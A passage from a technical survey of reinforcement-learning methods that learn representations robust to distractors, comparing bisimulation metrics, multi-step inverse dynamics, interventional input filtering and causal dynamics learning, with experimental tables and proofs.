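Nobody can compute this metric directly for camera images, because there are too many states and the maximum covers every action. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, instead trained an encoder whose features are as far apart as the metric says they should be. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), repeats these steps:

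1. The agent acts with its current encoder and policy, and stores each observation, action, reward and next observation.
2. It draws a batch of stored steps and pairs each one with another step chosen at random.
3. For each pair, it adds the difference in reward to the discounted distance between the next features that a learned dynamics model predicts. The sum is the target distance.
4. It adjusts the encoder to bring the distance between the two sets of features closer to the target.
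5. It trains the dynamics model to predict the next features, and trains the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions.

With $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the features of the two observations, the encoder's loss is

$$J(\phi)=\Big(\|z_1-z_2\|_1-|r_1-r_2|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid z_1,a_1),\,\hat P(\cdot\mid z_2,a_2)\big)\Big)^2.$$

The dynamics model predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so a simple formula gives the Wasserstein distance $W_2$ between two predictions from their means and spreads. DBC has no decoder that reconstructs the image, so storing the television picture does not in itself reduce the encoder's training loss.

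The method has a bound on how much value an agent can lose by merging nearby states, but the bound is loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and distances are scaled to the same range, merging states within a distance of $\varepsilon$ changes the best return by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 200, twice the largest possible return. Errors in the learned distances make it even looser.

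In the original experiments on simulated robots, a method based on image reconstruction generally did best against plain backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the other methods when natural videos played behind the robot. DBC also transferred from a background of moving coloured circles to natural videos without further training. After 100,000 training steps on a simulated motorway, DBC drove an average of 179 metres per episode, compared with 123 for SAC and 107 for DeepMDP, a method that learns features by predicting rewards and its own next features. However, DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP, and each method had only three training runs.

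Zhang and colleagues connect the method to causality by arguing that groups of bisimilar states correspond to the reward's causal ancestors. This doesn't hold in the room with the timer. The programme on the television reveals how soon the target will move, so two images with the same arm and target positions but different programmes are followed by different rewards. Even an exact bisimulation metric would retain information about the television, because it groups observations by what they predict.

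They also conclude that the features should work for any new reward that depends on a subset of the old reward's ancestors. In support, they froze an encoder trained on a walking robot and used it to train policies for standing and running. But bisimulation can merge different values of a relevant variable. Suppose the old reward depends only on the gap between an arm and a target, and the ends of the track are far away. An image with the arm at 3 and the target at 5 then has a bisimulation distance of zero from one with the arm at 4 and the target at 6. A new reward for parking the arm at 0 depends only on the arm's position, which was an ancestor of the old reward, but the features may not encode that position.

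### How practical versions lose the guarantee

*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an exogenous block MDP, the exact metric gives distance zero to any two observations with the same task state. An encoder that reproduced the metric exactly would therefore remove all the noise. DBC and its successors use a different metric, which compares states only under the agent's current policy. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) also uses this kind of distance, in a world model for planning.

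The policy-dependent metric can separate observations that should be grouped together, even when the policy is optimal. Suppose two images differ only in what a television is showing, and in both the agent can choose between a reward of 0.9 now and a reward of 1 one step later. With $\gamma=0.9$, both choices are worth 0.9, so an optimal policy may take the first when the news is on and the second when a film is on. The immediate rewards then differ by 0.9 and the next ones by 1, so the distance between the images is $0.9+0.9\times1=1.8$. The exact metric avoids this by comparing both images under the same action. The policy-dependent metric is also guaranteed to group them if the policy ignores the television, but the encoder is meant to produce such a policy in the first place.

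Sampling causes another error. Two visits to the same state should have distance zero, because the average reward there is the same each time. But if the agent acts at random in that state and receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, two sampled rewards differ by 1 half the time, so the target distance is 0.5 on average. The rewards also come from stored experience, much of it collected by older policies, and the dynamics model is only approximate. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) adds that DBC does not guarantee the largest possible groups of equivalent states, and that its predictive model can lead the encoder to capture noise that is correlated over time, such as a television programme.

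### Seven agents on 34 tasks

Luo and colleagues tested whether these flaws matter much in practice by comparing five metric-learning methods with two agents that use no metric, SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP adds two losses to SAC. One trains the encoder so that a small network can predict the reward from the features. The other, called self-prediction, trains it so that the current features and action predict the next features.

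The comparison covered 20 tasks in which the agent reads a list of state variables and 14 in which it sees camera images, all from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated robots. Luo and colleagues added several kinds of noise:

- With state variables, they appended random numbers to the list, varying either how many there were or how large. In a harder version on six tasks, they also mixed the real variables and the noise together, so that every input contained some of both.
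- With images, they replaced the background with a still picture, a video or random pixels, and tested some agents on backgrounds they had not seen in training.

This made 370 combinations of task and noise. Each method had 12 training runs per combination with state variables and 5 per combination with images. A run's score is its average return over ten evaluations at around two million steps, and the maximum return is 1,000.

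They also measured directly how well each encoder removed noise. Let $P$ be the average distance between the features of two observations that share the same task state but have different noise, and let $N$ be the average distance between the features of two observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

$$\mathrm{DF}=\frac{N-P}{N+P}.$$

An encoder that ignores noise completely has $P=0$ and a factor of 1. If noise moves the features as much as a change of task state does, the factor is about 0. If $P=1$ and $N=3$, the factor is 0.5.

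The table averages the returns that Luo and colleagues list for individual tasks. The noisy state variables include 32 random numbers with a standard deviation of 8, the largest they tried.

| Method | What trains the encoder besides SAC's own loss | Noisy state variables | Images, plain background | Images, greyscale video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Nothing | 502 | 675 | 654 |
| DeepMDP | Reward prediction and self-prediction | 506 | 699 | 661 |
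| DBC | Metric and both predictions | 304 | 513 | 288 |
| DBC-normed | As DBC, with a cap on the size of the features | 642 | 692 | 481 |
| MICo | Metric based on sampled next observations | 552 | 707 | 709 |
| RAP | Metric corrected for random rewards, and both predictions | 469 | 801 | 726 |
| SimSR | Metric between features of fixed length, and self-prediction | 843 | 675 | 649 |

DBC was consistently the weakest method. SAC, which has no special mechanism for ignoring backgrounds, lost only 21 points when greyscale videos replaced the plain background. Greyscale video had been the usual test for these methods, so much of the earlier evidence came from a setting that barely affects an ordinary agent's performance. Colour videos were harder to generalise across, and random pixels were the hardest background overall. The results with images are uncertain because the 95% intervals for some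 tasks span several hundred points in either direction.

RAP's lead on images is weak evidence about its metric, although both RAP and SimSR look like successes for metric learning. Luo and colleagues kept RAP's published settings, which give one part of its distance a weight of one in a million, and they note that this almost disables metric learning. RAP also had a larger representation than most of the other methods and used different learning rates.

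SimSR's lead on noisy state variables has a better-tested explanation. SimSR scales its features to a fixed length, which most of the other methods did not do on these tasks. Luo and colleagues therefore added layer normalisation to the encoders. This operation shifts and rescales each set of features so that their average and spread stay within a steady range. They tested it on six tasks with the same strong noise:

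| Task | DeepMDP | DeepMDP with layer normalisation | SimSR | DBC with layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balance | 929 | 995 | 1,000 | 944 |
| Finger, easy turn | 327 | 955 | 927 | 194 |
| Walker, run | 348 | 776 | 761 | 343 |
| Quadruped, run | 381 | 891 | 847 | 291 |
| Finger, hard turn | 168 | 926 | 885 | 96 |
| Hopper, hop | 31 | 195 | 234 | 6 |

Layer normalisation raised the average return of DeepMDP, which has no metric loss, from 364 to 790, slightly above SimSR's 776. In a separate test, Luo and colleagues removed self-prediction from a basic version of SimSR and found that the method's success depended on it.

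All of these agents train their encoders with several losses at once, so Luo and colleagues also isolated the effect of the metric loss. They trained a separate encoder on data collected by a SAC agent, without letting the encoder influence the agent's behaviour. Trained on the metric loss alone, this encoder removed some noise, but less than one trained on self-prediction alone. Adding the metric loss to self-prediction generally did not further improve the denoising factor. They concluded that the separate benefit of the metric loss was marginal.

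This is strong evidence about these five approximations on simulated robots, but it doesn't rule out a better approximation of the exact metric. It is also weak evidence about sample efficiency, because a method that reaches a return of 950 after 200,000 steps gets the same final score as one that takes 1.9 million. Luo and colleagues plot learning curves for individual tasks, but they don't report how many steps each method needed to reach a given return. They do report that, with images, each DBC update took about twice as long as a SAC update, and each DeepMDP update about 1.4 times as long.

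### Bisimulation without a distance

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, try to learn the groups of equivalent states without estimating any distances. Their method, VIBES, learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined sequences of features, as Dreamer does. It replaces Dreamer's image reconstruction with this objective, which training tries to maximise:

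$$\mathbb E\sum_t\left[\log\frac{\hat p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})}{\hat p_\psi(s_t\mid \text{full history before } t)}+\log \hat p_\theta(r_t\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ stands for the features at time $t$. The last term favors features that predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next features. The numerator uses only the previous features and action, while the denominator comes from a second network, the adversary, which also receives all the earlier observations. If the encoder discards the velocity of a pole, the adversary can recover it from earlier images and make a better prediction. The fraction then falls below 1 on average, and the encoder can raise the objective by keeping the velocity.

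Freed and colleagues prove that the objective equals a constant minus the sum of the useful information missing from the features and the error of the predictive models. An encoder that kept the whole history would miss no useful information, so the objective alone does not make the encoder discard the television. The pressure to discard it comes from a limit on how much information the features can convey. The encoder must express each observation as a vector of 50 numbers, scaled to length 1, and the method then adds a little random noise to the vector. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover this bottleneck. VIBES, like DBC, is therefore not guaranteed to remove noise from the observations.

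They tested it on the Distracting Control Suite, which makes standard robot tasks harder by playing videos behind the robot, changing its colour and moving the camera. They used the easiest level with all three distractions at once. Agents trained with four background videos and were tested with four others after 500,000 steps. Some results for competing methods came from earlier papers.

| Method | Mean return over six tasks |
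|---|---|
| DBC | 68 |
| DreamerV3 | 277 |
| CURL | 391 |
| VIBES network trained to reconstruct images | 417 |
| CoRe | 586 |
| HRSSM | 599 |
| VIBES without the adversary | 606 |
| VIBES | 701 |

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* introduces HRSSM, a successful agent that combines a bisimulation loss with masking parts of the image. CURL and CoRe learn by matching related views or predictions. VIBES did significantly better than all of them on average, although CURL and CoRe both beat it on the walking task.

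VIBES scored 424 points more than DreamerV3, and comparing its versions suggests where the gain comes from. The VIBES network scores 140 points more than DreamerV3 even when it learns by reconstructing images, so about a third of the gain comes from the network and other details of training. Predicting features instead of images adds another 189 points, and the adversary adds the last 95. These shares might have been different if the researchers had made the changes in another order.

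Without its adversary, VIBES predicts rewards and its own next features from a representation with a fixed norm. This makes it similar to DeepMDP with normalised features, which did so well in Luo and colleagues' study. Two groups, using different agents and different kinds of noise, thus obtained most of the available benefit from self-prediction, reward prediction and control over the norm of the features.

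The adversary contributes less, but removing it lowered the average on every task. Freed and colleagues expect it to matter most when distractions partly hide the robot, because the encoder then has to carry information forward from earlier images. On a task where a robot arm turns a tap in front of a still background, removing the adversary lowered the return from 757 to 365, because two of the six training runs failed to learn. On a cube-lifting task, the difference was not significant.

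Reacher, one of the six tasks, resembles the moving target on the workbench: an arm has to touch a goal whose position varies at random. VIBES scored 930, or 925 without the adversary, and the next best method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many other methods focus on what actions influence and so neglect the goal, whereas VIBES has to keep information about the goal to predict the reward. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepMDP also has to predict the reward and scored only 136 on the same task in Luo and colleagues' study, even with a plain background and four times as many steps.

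The Reacher encoder is also a real example of merged values. Freed and colleagues found that it placed images close together when the arm and goal had the same relative position but were rotated together. This is efficient for reaching the goal, but a new task that required the arm to point north would need the absolute angle, which such features may not preserve. Freed and colleagues acknowledge that VIBES must relearn its representation when the reward changes.

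A low score on the Distracting Control Suite may mean that the agent learned little in 500,000 steps, or that it learned well but did not generalize to new videos. Scores on the training videos would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison does not include them.

Two other experiments by Freed and colleagues test learning speed more directly. In the first, on the cube and tap tasks, VIBES used 100,000 interactions and DreamerV3 used about 203,000. VIBES had slightly lower averages on both tasks, but the differences were not significant. In the second, a simulated snake with 100 segments had to swim to a target using 401 sensor readings. Over four runs, VIBES learned faster and reached higher returns than both DreamerV3 and a version of VIBES that reconstructs the readings. This task had no added distractors, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from not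 having to reproduce hundreds of readings.

### Before the first reward

In DBC, every difference between observations has to come from a difference in reward. Suppose the robot arm earns 1 when it touches the target and 0 otherwise, and has not touched it yet, so all the stored rewards are 0. An encoder that gives every image the same features then has zero loss, because the features, the rewards and the predicted next features all have a difference of zero. The exact metric would separate an arm that is one step from the target from one that is ten steps away, but the stored data don't show this difference. An agent with such features can't tell where its arm is, which makes it harder to find the reward that would correct the encoder.

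Self-prediction does not solve the problem in principle, since constant features are easy to predict. The VIBES objective does not solve it either when all rewards are equal. More generally, *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* notes that bisimulation features may omit things the agent needs for control if the reward is not expressive enough.

Luo and colleagues report a suggestive case from a task in which the agent has to swing up a pole attached to a cart. With greyscale videos in the background, DBC scored 827 on the ordinary version of the task and 0 on a version with sparse rewards. The sparse reward alone did not cause the failure, because DBC reached 732 on that version with a plain background. MICo, another metric method, scored 802 with the videos and the sparse reward, more than SAC's 651. With the noisiest state variables, SAC scored 0, while DBC reached 527 and SimSR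 844. Sparse rewards and distractions together are hard for several kinds of agent, and these figures don't show that the metric loss makes DBC vulnerable. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) removes the dependence on reward by grouping states according to what the agent's actions can change.

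## Keeping only what the agent's actions can change

Inverse dynamics trains an encoder using the actions the agent took, so it needs no rewards. A network receives the features of one observation and of a later one, and predicts the action the agent took after the earlier one. On the workbench, if the arm is at position 3 in the first image and position 4 in the second, the action was a move to the right. The television pictures contain no information about the move, so the encoder can drop them without making the prediction worse.

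In an exogenous block MDP this holds exactly, provided that the policy that collected the data ignored the exogenous part. Let $s$ be the part of the hidden state that responds to actions, and let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the policy chooses action $a$. For consecutive observations $x$ and $x'$,

$$P(a \mid x,x')=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,b)}.$$

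The probability that one television picture follows another is the same for every action, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. The same is true of observations several steps apart. The formula allows the encoder to drop the television but does not require it to, so these methods also limit how much information the features can carry.

### Positions that one step cannot separate

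Suppose an arm moves between nine positions in a three-by-three grid, and walls block sideways moves within the middle row. If the arm is told to move into a wall, it stays where it is. An encoder could give all three middle positions the same features without making any one-step prediction worse. For example, the arm can enter the middle row from the top left only by moving down, so the network can infer that action without distinguishing between the middle positions. But an agent with these features can't plan, because it can't tell which of the three top positions it would reach by moving up from the middle row.

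Predicting the first action from observations two steps apart requires the network to represent the middle left and middle right positions differently. From the top centre, the arm reaches the middle left by moving left and then down, and the middle right by moving right and then down, so the first action depends on the end position.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, built an algorithm called AC-State on this idea. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

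1. The agent acts at random and stores its observations and actions.
2. The algorithm draws a stored observation $x_t$ and another from $k$ steps later, with $k$ chosen at random between 1 and a maximum $K$.
3. The encoder $f$ turns each observation into one of a limited number of codes.
4. A classifier receives both codes and $k$, and predicts the action $a_t$. Training reduces the loss $-\log P(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}); k)$ together with a penalty on the information in the codes.
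5. The algorithm counts how often each action leads from one code to another, which gives the agent a map for planning.

The theorem applies to an encoder that predicts actions as well as possible with the fewest codes. It assumes unlimited data, a finite number of controllable states, deterministic responses to actions, and a route from every state to every other. The last condition excludes a robot that can get permanently stuck.

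Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm with nine positions and walls between some of them. A television, flashing lights and moving toy birds surrounded the arm. The researchers recorded 14,000 random moves over six hours, then tested how accurately a separate network could predict the arm's position from each method's features.

| Method | Position accuracy | Error in the learned map |
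|---|---|---|
| AC-State | 99.83% | 0.52% |
| One-step inverse dynamics | 86.75% | 16.6% |
| Contrastive learning | 33.05% | 66.1% |
| Predicting the next image | 21.30% | 76.4% |
| Reconstructing the image | 20.82% | 82.2% |

The one-step method confused the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. The methods that model whole images kept information about the television instead of the arm. The experiment showed that AC-State can find the controllable state on a physical robot, but did not measure whether the features help an agent learn a rewarded task.

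### How far ahead to look

Lamb and colleagues' proof sets $K$ to $D$, the largest number of moves needed to get from any state to any other. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that this can be too short. In one example, an agent at a junction $a$ can take a short loop, $a \to d \to a$, or a long one, $a \to b \to c \to a$, and has no choice anywhere else. No state is more than three moves from another, so $D=3$. But for any given number of moves up to three, the agent can reach at most one of $c$ and $d$ from the junction. Predictions up to three steps ahead therefore never require the encoder to distinguish them, and AC-State merges them. Predictions four steps ahead would require it to, because being at $c$ after four moves means that the agent took the short loop first, while being at $d$ means that it took the long one first.

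If any horizon is long enough, then $2D^2+D$ steps is long enough, and some problems need about $D^2/2$. The nine-position grid has $D=4$, so 36 steps is a safe choice, although two are enough.

AC-State may fail at any horizon if the dynamics are periodic, meaning that the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of moves. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes, each of which passes through two states before returning to the start. Knowing the route is enough to infer the first action, so AC-State merges the two states on each route. The merged state then sometimes leads to itself and sometimes to the start, and the agent can't predict which. Levine and colleagues fix this by also training a network to predict the next code from the current code and action. The encoder has to split the merged state to make this prediction accurate. They prove that, with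 unlimited data and a long enough horizon, any encoder that minimises both losses recovers a correct controllable state.

"Correct" here means only that the encoder loses nothing the agent can control. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the one-step problem with a ring of six positions, where every move goes one place forwards or backwards. At any horizon, an encoder can merge opposite positions, which leaves a ring of three. The extra network doesn't prevent this, because moves around the smaller ring are perfectly predictable. The merge loses only whether the agent is on an odd or even position, which the agent can't control because it depends only on where it started and how many moves it has made. But an agent that earns a reward at only one of two opposite positions still has to tell them apart.

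Most robots have continuous positions and commands, which these proofs don't cover. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) trains a world model with one-step inverse dynamics in a continuous setting. The paper acknowledges that its method also lacks the multi-step prediction and the limit on the number of codes that the theory requires.

### Effects that random actions rarely reveal

An encoder can't learn about an effect that never occurs in its data. Lamb and colleagues made this problem severe in a maze with 68 positions by having a third of all actions send the agent back to the start. An agent acting at random had about a 0.03% chance of making 20 moves in a row without a reset, and it reached no more than a quarter of the maze within 25,000 steps.

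A second version of AC-State uses its own unfinished map to explore. It picks a code it has rarely seen, takes one random action and then plans a route to that code. The classifier trains only on the random action. This version reached all 68 positions within the same number of steps, while the image also showed eight other agents moving through their own mazes.

The earlier algorithm from Efroni and colleagues, called PPE, uses its fixed starting state to explore systematically. It builds up a list of action sequences, or paths:

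1. It extends every path on the list by each possible action.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the extended paths at random, follows it without looking at the observations on the way, and records the final observation.
3. It trains a classifier to infer the path from that observation.
4. If the classifier gives two paths nearly the same probability for every observation, they probably lead to the same state, so the algorithm deletes one of them.

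At most one path per state should then remain at each step, which keeps the list short. The number of episodes PPE needs grows with the square of the number of task states times the number of actions. Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on combination locks with 10 actions and up to 40 steps, with added random bits that changed over time. PPE solved every lock within 500,000 episodes. PPO with an exploration bonus solved the 5-step and 10-step locks but not the longer ones. One-step inverse dynamics and bisimulation failed even at 5 steps. The one-step method had trouble separating two good states when no single earlier state led to both, the same weakness as in the arm's middle row.

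### When the policy follows the television

These methods need data from a policy that ignores the exogenous part of the state. Suppose the data come instead from a skilled arm in the room with the timer. It moves left when the target is on the left, which is also when the news is on. The television programme then helps predict the arm's next action, so a representation trained with inverse dynamics may keep information about the television even though no action affects it.

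Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026), in *Discovering What You Can Control*, remove this link by experiment. Their method, Interventional Boundary Discovery (IBD), works on a list of numerical inputs:

1. The agent completes 80 runs of 200 steps with a simple policy whose actions rise and fall in waves and respond weakly to the state.
2. It completes another 80 runs in which it draws every action uniformly at random.
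3. For each input in each run, the method computes the average size of the change over 1, 5 and 10 steps.
4. It tests whether these averages differ between the two sets of runs, corrects for the number of tests, and keeps the inputs that differ.

A random action can't depend on the timer. The television changes the same way in both sets of runs, while the arm moves differently. The correction is meant to keep the expected share of wrongly selected inputs below 5%.

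Liu and colleagues added 6, 50 or 100 distractors to simulated robot tasks. In the larger sets, many distractors had the same statistics as real inputs or drifted over an episode as a reward might. They trained SAC for 300,000 steps on all the inputs, on those that IBD selected, or on only the real ones (the "oracle"). The table gives average returns over five training runs.

| Task (real inputs) | Distractors | All inputs | IBD | Oracle |
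|---|---|---|---|---|
| walker_walk (24) | 6 | 857 | 854 | 785 |
| | 50 | 902 | 792 | 785 |
| | 100 | 414 | 842 | 785 |
| cheetah_run (17) | 6 | 508 | 429 | 472 |
| | 50 | 113 | 479 | 472 |
| | 100 | 63 | 436 | 472 |
| reacher_hard (6) | 6 | 748 | 939 | 925 |
| | 50 | 12 | 929 | 925 |
| | 100 | 8 | 907 | 925 |

The number of distractors per real input predicts failure better than the number of distractors alone. The walker still learns with 50 distractors, about two for each real input, but the same number ruins learning on Reacher. A finer sweep from 6 to 150 distractors, with three training runs per point, showed the same pattern. Once distractors outnumbered real inputs, doubling the ratio cut the unfiltered agent's return by about 70% on the fitted curve, while IBD's return barely changed.

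Filtering made no useful difference in four of the 12 settings. The walker with 6 or 50 distractors and the cheetah with 6 did at least as well with all the inputs as with the filtered ones. In the hopping task, even the oracle averaged only 6 points, so distractors were not the agent's main difficulty.

Across the 12 settings, about 95% of the inputs that IBD selected were real, and it found about 95% of the real ones. It did worst on the hopper, where it missed a quarter of the real inputs. Liu and colleagues also built a version of the timer problem in which a hidden process influenced both the actions and 12 distractors. They scored each method by F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the selection and equals 1 when both are perfect. IBD scored 0.95, compared with 0.73 for multi-step inverse dynamics and 0.40 for choosing the inputs that share the most information with the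 actions. The last method scored 0.92 when the hidden process influenced neither the actions nor the distractors.

The test takes 32,000 steps, about 11% as many as training, and the agent can reuse the result for every later task with the same inputs. On the cheetah with 100 distractors, the filtered agent earned about seven times the return of the unfiltered one. This is good evidence that filtering can save data when artificial distractors outnumber real inputs, but it doesn't show how many steps the unfiltered agent would have needed to catch up.

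IBD can also miss real effects. Its standard test measures how much an input fluctuates, so it misses an action that raises a temperature to a new steady level without altering its fluctuations. Liu and colleagues built six such inputs for each of three tasks. The standard test detected almost none of them, while a version that also compared average levels detected them all. Neither version can detect an effect in a state that none of the 160 runs reaches. Random actions may also be unsafe on a physical robot.

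### Planning with the controllable part

When the input is a camera image, an encoder has to separate what the agent's actions can change from what they can't, because individual pixels are not meaningful variables. *CF-JEPA* divides 192 features into 128 controllable ones, which should respond to actions, and 64 uncontrollable ones, which should not. It predicts the next controllable features from the present ones and the action, and the next uncontrollable features without the action. One network learns to recover the action from the controllable features. Another learns to recover it from the uncontrollable features, while the encoder learns to prevent this. A further loss spreads the features out to keep them from becoming constant.

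When it acts, the agent receives an image of the desired result. It simulates many action sequences and chooses the one whose predicted controllable features come closest to those of that image.

The experiments compare it with LeWM, a similar world model that does not recover actions, and with the model from *Sensorimotor World Models*, which recovers the action from all its features. The distractors were coloured rectangles that moved along the edges of the image without covering the task. The table gives success rates.

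| Task | Distractors | LeWM | Sensorimotor | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | None | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| | 2 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a block | None | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| | 2 | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | 64 | – | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Moving between two rooms | None | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | 32 | – | 0.46 | 0.82 |

With two distractors, recovering the action was enough to protect performance on the block and room tasks, and splitting the features gave no clear further benefit. The split model did much better on Reacher and with many distractors, but it also has the loss that spreads features out, which the sensorimotor model lacks. None of the three models uses both that loss and action recovery without a split, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the split itself contributes.

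In scenes without distractors, CF-JEPA did worse than LeWM on Reacher and on pushing a block. CF-JEPA sets aside 64 features for what the agent can't control. The paper suggests that the block task had nothing of that kind, so useful information ended up in those features. In support of this, the controllable features revealed the block's position and angle more accurately after training with distractors than without them.

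On a fourth task, moving a cube, the sensorimotor model and CF-JEPA performed about equally well, even with 128 rectangles. But this task was a weak test of perception, because success did not change even when the camera no longer showed the robot. The commands specified where the gripper should go, so the agent needed only the goal image. In a reaching task with 16 distractors, where the agent had to see its own joints, CF-JEPA succeeded 83% of the time with a tolerance of 6 centimetres and 35% with a tolerance of 2 centimetres, compared with 79% and 22% for the sensorimotor model.

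### Videos without recorded actions

Inverse dynamics can ignore the television because the training data include the true action, but most videos have no action labels. Latent action models therefore infer a code for whatever happened between two frames, and learn it by reconstructing the second frame from the first frame and the code. Lee and colleagues prove for a linear version that this code must carry information about the new background, because that background appears only in the second frame.

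They also tested a trained model on pairs of videos in which robots with different bodies made the same movement. When they inferred the code using a second frame from the other video, the reconstruction showed the other robot. The model had partly copied the frame instead of encoding the movement.

This leakage harms policies built on such codes. In *Segment to Focus*, Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026) tested a standard latent action model on four simulated movement tasks. Its policies earned 24% of the expert's return on clean videos and 8% on videos with moving backgrounds, camera motion and changing colours. When the researchers counted reconstruction errors only on the robot's own pixels, which an existing segmentation model located, the figures rose to 49% and 36%.

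### The light, the target and the blocked camera

The controllability rule keeps the workbench's indicator light in the representation, which only doubles the number of states. But under the same rule, a robot that can push ten irrelevant objects, each to any of ten places, has to distinguish $10^{10}$ arrangements that make no difference to its task.

Losing the target is worse. Its motion cancels from the inverse-dynamics formula for the same reason the television's does. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere on a track 10 units long, an arm that can't see it does best by waiting in the middle, where its average distance from the target is 2.5 units. More training on the same features can't reduce that distance. AC-State's guarantee of optimal behaviour does not cover such tasks. The rule does keep uncontrollable objects that change what actions do, such as an obstacle that blocks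 the arm.

IBD's success on Reacher is consistent with this, because the task's six standard inputs include the target's position relative to the fingertip, which changes whenever the arm moves. If they gave the target's position on the table instead, IBD would discard it. The benchmark counts every original input as controllable, so it can't reveal this fault.

Occlusion causes a different problem. If a trolley rolls between the camera and the arm, the agent can still control the arm's position, but the image no longer shows it. The agent can't infer the action from two images if one of them hides the result, so it has to remember what it saw earlier. *CF-JEPA* tested longer rectangles that partly covered the robot, but only on the cube task, where the agent hardly needed the images.

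One way to restore a lost target is to supply it from outside, as *CF-JEPA* does with a goal image. The agent then needs to know only how to move the arm to the position shown in the image. This works for a stationary target, but the image goes out of date once the target moves.

Efroni and colleagues suggest another approach that uses the controllable state only for exploration. PPE's paths still reach every controllable state even when the reward depends on something exogenous. A second algorithm can then follow these paths and learn a policy from the full observations, so it can use the target. The amount of data needed still doesn't grow with the number of exogenous states, but the second algorithm needs more computation than planning on the small map.

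The encoder can also learn to predict rewards alongside actions. Reward prediction encourages it to keep the target, as with VIBES on Reacher, and even a small share of reward labels helped in Pendharkar's experiment. The combined features would include the arm, the target and the light, and could still leave out an unrelated television. In the room with the timer, however, reward prediction can cause the encoder to include the television again.

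## Learning which state variables affect which others

An agent can keep the right variables and still learn the wrong dependencies between them. Suppose the workbench's indicator light happened to be on whenever the target moved quickly. A model that predicts every variable from all the others may then use the light to predict the target, and predict badly once the coincidence ends. Removing the light from the state would prevent this, but a later task may need it. Some methods therefore learn the arrows of the causal graph, which show which variables affect which others, so that the agent can ignore the light when it predicts the target and still use it for other purposes.

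Like ExoRL, these methods need a ready-made list of variables, called a factored state.

### Predicting with and without each candidate cause

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, introduced a method called CDL. They describe a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. A dense model, which predicts each variable from all the others, may mispredict door A when the clock shows a time that never occurred in training. CDL looks for the inputs that each prediction needs:

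1. The agent records transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. It needs no rewards.
2. For each variable, CDL trains a network to predict the next value from the action and all the current variables.
3. It trains the same network to make this prediction with one current variable hidden.
4. It compares the two predictions on data held back from training. If hiding the variable makes the prediction worse by more than a set threshold, CDL draws an arrow from that variable to the next value.
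5. It does this for every pair of variables, and tests the action's effect on each variable in the same way.
6. It keeps the variables that actions can change, directly or through others, along with any variables that influence those. It drops the rest.

The quantity in step 4 is the conditional mutual information between variable $i$ now and variable $j$ at the next step:

$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij}=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1}\mid a_t,\,s_t\text{ without }s^i_t)}\right].$$

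The conditional mutual information is zero when variable $i$ adds no information about $j$ beyond what the action and the other variables provide. Comparing it with a threshold tests for conditional independence.

Testing each pair of $n$ variables against every possible set of up to $k$ others would take on the order of $n^{k+2}$ tests, according to *CausalXRL* (2026). CDL needs only about $n^2$ tests because it holds all the other variables fixed at once. It also needs only $n$ networks. Each network turns every input into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position across these lists, so CDL can hide an input by setting its numbers to minus infinity.

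On the workbench, CDL would keep the light and drop the moving target, as other methods based on controllability would. Wang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge their abstraction can't support a reward that depends on a dropped variable, such as a reward for opening a door only at one o'clock. They assume such tasks are uncommon, and they supply goals to the agent separately.

### When a useful predictor is a cause

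Spurious features can improve predictions too. CDL's theorem shows that its test nevertheless finds only real arrows under these assumptions:

- The listed variables describe the whole state, so earlier states add nothing to a prediction based on the present one.
- The statistical dependencies match the graph, with no effects that cancel out exactly.
- Every variable affects its own next value.
- Each influence takes exactly one time step.
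- Once the current state and action are known, the next values of different variables are independent.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose hiding variable $i$ worsens the prediction of $j$, although no arrow connects them. Some third factor must then affect both. If that factor is on the list, the network already receives it as input, and hiding $i$ would make no difference. If it is not on the list, the present value of $i$ reflects both the unlisted factor and the previous value of $i$. Knowing the previous value would help isolate the unlisted factor and so predict $j$. This contradicts the first assumption, that the past can't help once the present is known, so an arrow must connect $i$ and $j$.

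The argument therefore assumes that there are no lasting hidden causes. If the timer in the training room is missing from the list of variables, the television programme helps predict when the target will move, and the test produces a false arrow from the television to the target.

Redundant variables cause the opposite error. If two sensors report the arm's position exactly, hiding either one doesn't make predictions worse, because the other remains. The test then deletes both arrows, though the model needs one of them. Wang, Xiao and colleagues warn against including both a robot's joint angles and its hand position among the state variables.

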